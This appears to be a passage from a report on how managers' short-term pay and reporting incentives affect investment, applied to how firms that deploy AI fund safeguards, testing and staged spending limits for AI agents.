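Companies often pay chief executives partly in shares or options that they can't sell or use until the award "vests" on a set date. A CEO who owns $20 million of shares but will sell only $1 million this quarter gets an extra $50,000 in cash if the share price rises 5%. The remaining shares give the CEO a reason to care about later years. Short-term incentives therefore depend on how much CEOs expect to sell soon rather than their total holding.

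Vesting dates usually follow from awards made years earlier, which makes them useful for studying whether such incentives affect investment. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, estimated how much of each CEO's pay vested in each quarter. When vesting was one standard deviation higher, CEOs sold about $140,000 more in shares, and growth in spending on research and equipment was lower by 0.2% of the firm's assets on an annual basis, or 11% of the average investment rate.

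The CEOs seem to have benefited. In quarters when more of their pay vested, their companies were more likely to announce good news about expected profits, and the CEOs tended to sell shares in the days after these announcements. The companies were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but not by a wide one.

These cuts weren't necessarily harmful. Boards might schedule vesting for periods when they expect fewer good opportunities, but the result held when Edmans and colleagues used only awards at least two years old. Or, if CEOs tend to invest too much, a reason to watch the share price would make them more efficient. But the researchers found no other sign of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs relative to sales. The link between vesting and cuts was also weaker at firms with large shareholders and at firms with younger CEOs, who have more of their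 careers to lose if the company declines. These tests are indirect, and Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, accepts that it is hard to show that actions caused by CEOs' incentives reduce a company's long-term value.

A change in accounting rules offers a sharper test. From 2005, American companies had to count employees' stock options as an expense, including options granted earlier that had not yet vested. They could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest early. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, by Ladika and Sautner, studies 723 firms that did so. The rule took effect on different dates depending on when a firm's financial year ended, so similar firms tended to let options vest early in different years for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

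Firms cut investment in the year they removed the vesting periods, by $14 million at the median firm. Their profits and share prices then rose temporarily, and over the next year their CEOs exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares. According to a summary by the Frankfurt School, the business school where Sautner taught, a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of options released early lowered the investment rate by 41% of its earlier average.

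This is better evidence of cause and effect than the study of ordinary vesting dates, though the firms still chose whether to release options early. Some of the effect may have come from CEOs who were about to leave. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that the rate of voluntary CEO departures rose from 6% to 19% after firms removed vesting periods, because CEOs no longer forfeited unvested options by leaving.

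Neither study of investment measured safety spending. If CEOs cut it in the same proportion as investment, the harm would depend on how much the firm was spending before. In the earlier example, where a deployer should spend about $216,000 to reduce a $1 million expected loss, an 11% cut leaves the firm only about $2,000 a year worse off, because the last dollars it spent reduced the expected loss by barely more than a dollar each. A 41% cut leaves it about $35,000 worse off. Both figures would be larger if the firm was already spending too little or if outsiders bore part of the loss.

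### Paying managers for later results

These findings suggest that longer vesting periods would reduce short-termism, but companies that choose longer periods may already be more patient. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) addresses this problem by studying close votes. Between 1997 and 2012, shareholders of large US companies voted on 808 proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%, so later differences between them probably come from the result of the vote.

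On the day of the vote, shares in companies where the proposal narrowly passed gained 1.14% relative to shares in those where it narrowly failed. Their profits fell slightly the following year and rose later. They also spent more on research and scored higher on an index of how they treated employees, customers, the environment and communities. The improvement was largest for employees and the environment.

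We'd expect this pattern if pay had been making managers too impatient, but the share price effect seems large. For the median company in the sample, 1.14% is about $162 million, and the votes weren't binding. Investors may also have been reacting to shareholders defeating the board, which could matter for reasons unrelated to pay. Only 65 votes were within five percentage points of the threshold, so the estimate relies partly on a curve fitted to all 808 votes, although Flammer and Bansal got similar results with differently shaped curves. They also warn against applying the result to companies without activist shareholders, a group that would include most small deployers.

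Shareholder proposals may become harder to use. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Floats Twice-a-Year Reporting to Ease Company Burdens* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed ending its federal rule on such proposals and leaving them to state law and company rules.

Boards can also pay managers directly for safety. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied companies that tied executives' pay to social and environmental goals. The share of S&P 500 companies doing this rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013, and it was more common in industries with high emissions. The companies became more valuable and more oriented to the long term. But the study measured long-term orientation by how often a company's annual filing used phrases such as "long term" compared with "short term", so a higher score doesn't show that the company changed its budget.

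Such bonuses are so far mainly a suggestion in cybersecurity. Chong reports that Zhang Liandong, who co-wrote the study of spending cuts and data breaches, recommends longer vesting periods and bonuses linked to security goals. The study's result on short-term share incentives supports longer vesting more than it supports security bonuses.

Private firms can delay bonuses even though they have no traded shares. Suppose a manager's bonus is 5% of profit. The monitoring system lowers reported profit by $180,000 a year, before counting any losses it prevents, which costs the manager $9,000 a year. Suppose the firm also holds back $300,000 of the manager's past bonuses for three years and cancels the payment if a serious failure occurs. Monitoring lowers the yearly chance of failure from 8% to 2%, which raises the manager's chance of getting the money by about 16 percentage points. That increase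 is worth about $49,000 to the manager, compared with the $27,000 in bonuses lost over the three years.

A very impatient manager, with a discount rate of 80% a year, would still refuse, because the $49,000 is worth about $8,400 today and the lost bonuses about $9,300. Delayed pay can fail in the same way as late damages. A firm with such a manager would need to hold back more pay or reward something it can check this year, such as a passed test.

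Long vesting periods can also encourage short-termism when the board may replace the CEO before the options vest, as *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) shows in a theoretical model. A CEO who would lose unvested options if dismissed has more reason to produce good results quickly and keep the job. A firm can reduce this problem by letting dismissed managers keep awards that still depend on later results. Otherwise, a long vesting period could lead a manager to hide an AI failure rather than prevent it.

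### Reporting profits less often

Listed companies could also report profits less often. Investors often can't tell whether low profit this quarter comes from a good investment or a bad business, so a manager who worries about the share price may avoid investments that pay off slowly. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, explain why managers can keep doing this even when investors aren't fooled. Investors expect managers to cut useful spending, and they price the shares accordingly. If one manager stopped cutting, investors would see only the lower profit and mark the shares down further. Safety spending fits this theory well because outsiders can rarely see it or its results.

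Kraft and colleagues tested the theory on American companies between 1950 and 1970. The SEC required yearly reports from 1934, half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970, but some stock exchanges demanded quarterly reports earlier, so companies switched at different times. Those that had to report more often cut their investment in fixed assets by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets compared with companies whose schedule stayed the same, and the reduction lasted at least five years.

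The cuts came mainly in industries where equipment takes longer to pay off. Investment in inventories and other short-lived assets didn't fall. Sales growth and productivity declined afterwards, which counts against the idea that frequent reports had merely stopped managers from wasting money.

From 2007, UK companies had to publish statements between their half-yearly reports, until the regulator dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found that, by contrast, introducing and dropping this requirement each had virtually no effect on investment.

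Kraft and colleagues think the difference arose because the UK statements didn't have to contain financial results. An early version of the British study found that 94% of firms newly required to publish these statements gave no quarterly sales and profit figures. The explanation is plausible, but Nallareddy and colleagues also found no effect among the firms that did publish such figures, though there were so few that a moderate effect would be easy to miss. They also point out that American managers and investors have changed a great deal since 1970.

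The result of an experiment in *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* falls between the two results. Frequent reporting made participants modestly more short-termist, but they still invested too much. The best reading is that frequent financial reports can discourage long-term investment, but the American estimates from the 1950s and 1960s are probably too large to apply today.

The end of the UK requirement also suggests that making frequent reports optional changes little. By October 2016, only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped publishing them. Those that stopped were more likely to lose coverage by financial analysts, which could be bad for safety, since Bradley and colleagues found more injuries at firms that lost an analyst.

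American companies may soon have a similar choice. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) reports that the proposal received more than 200,000 comment letters and that Atkins defended it by saying companies could still report quarterly. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, found that about 99% of the individually filed letters opposed the proposal.

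Wealth Professional's *Investors resist SEC move to halve reporting frequency* (2026) reports that the SEC gave no timetable for its next step when comments closed in July. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the semi-annual reporting plan as a proposal, and reported that four Wharton professors think it overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Even if the SEC adopts the rule, it wouldn't affect private deployers, and most listed ones might keep reporting quarterly, as British companies did.

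### A separate hurdle rate for risk reduction

A deployer can change its own approval rules much faster. The simplest change is to judge safeguards by net present value, with a lower hurdle rate than for other projects and no payback limit. In the earlier model of a firm with fairly durable safeguards, lowering the hurdle rate from 80% to 15% raises the best stock of protection from $201,500 to about $371,000 and reduces the yearly loss by about $120,000.

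Some indirect evidence suggests that a special discount rate for safety would work. The discount rates that Gormsen and Huber studied seem to affect investment, and many firms in Deloitte's survey already use different timeframes for different kinds of AI. But neither source covers a special rate for safety.

Managers would have a reason to relabel ordinary projects as risk reduction. They might call a new customer database a "security upgrade" because it would pass at the 15% rate but not at 80%. To limit this, the firm could apply the lower rate only to the losses a project avoids and the higher rate to any extra sales it brings in. The firm would still need believable estimates of those losses, and a register of safety debts could supply some.

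### A fixed share of each project's budget

A deployer could instead reserve a share of each AI project's budget, say 10%, for testing, monitoring and review. This would stop a manager from leaving out safeguards to make a project pay back sooner. It would also protect spending on reviewers' wages, which a separate hurdle rate can't protect because review involves hardly any investment.

The weakness of setting safety spending at 10% of a project's cost is that cost is a poor guide to danger. Two agents that each cost $500,000 would both get $50,000 for safety, even if one drafts internal reports and the other pays suppliers. A cheap agent with access to the company's bank account would get almost nothing for safety.

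Instead, the firm could base the share on what the agent is allowed to do, for example by reserving money in proportion to the largest payment the agent can make without approval. No study shows how a fixed share affects AI failures. The nearest evidence is Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation of minimum spending on protection against ransomware, which provides little information about accidents.

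### No release without a passed test

A third option is to forbid a team to release an AI system until it passes certain tests. Spending on testing can then pay for itself by allowing an earlier release. Suppose an agent will earn a net $500,000 a year, or about $42,000 a month. If a $150,000 test environment lets the team pass the tests four months sooner, the team earns about $167,000 that it would otherwise have missed. A manager with a one-year payback limit would then want to buy the environment.

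The same pressure gives the team a reason to make the tests easier, so someone who doesn't benefit from an early release should set them and decide what counts as a pass. The firm would also have to repeat the tests when it changes the model or gives the agent new permissions. Many teams would need to start from scratch, like most of those Pan and colleagues interviewed.

A release rule works best in stages. A deployer might let an agent make payments of up to $100, then raise the limit to $1,000 after 3,000 consecutive payments without an error. If the agent's true error rate were one in a thousand or higher, it would have at most a 5% chance of such a run, provided the payments were similar and somebody checked every one. Even an impatient manager can see the reason to pay for those checks, because they would help the team earn more from the agent later.

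Testing alone can't give the same assurance about very rare failures. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one payment in a million goes wrong, the firm would need to see the agent make about three million payments without an error, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. For the largest payments, the firm would do better to keep a fixed limit or require a person's approval, however good the agent's record is.
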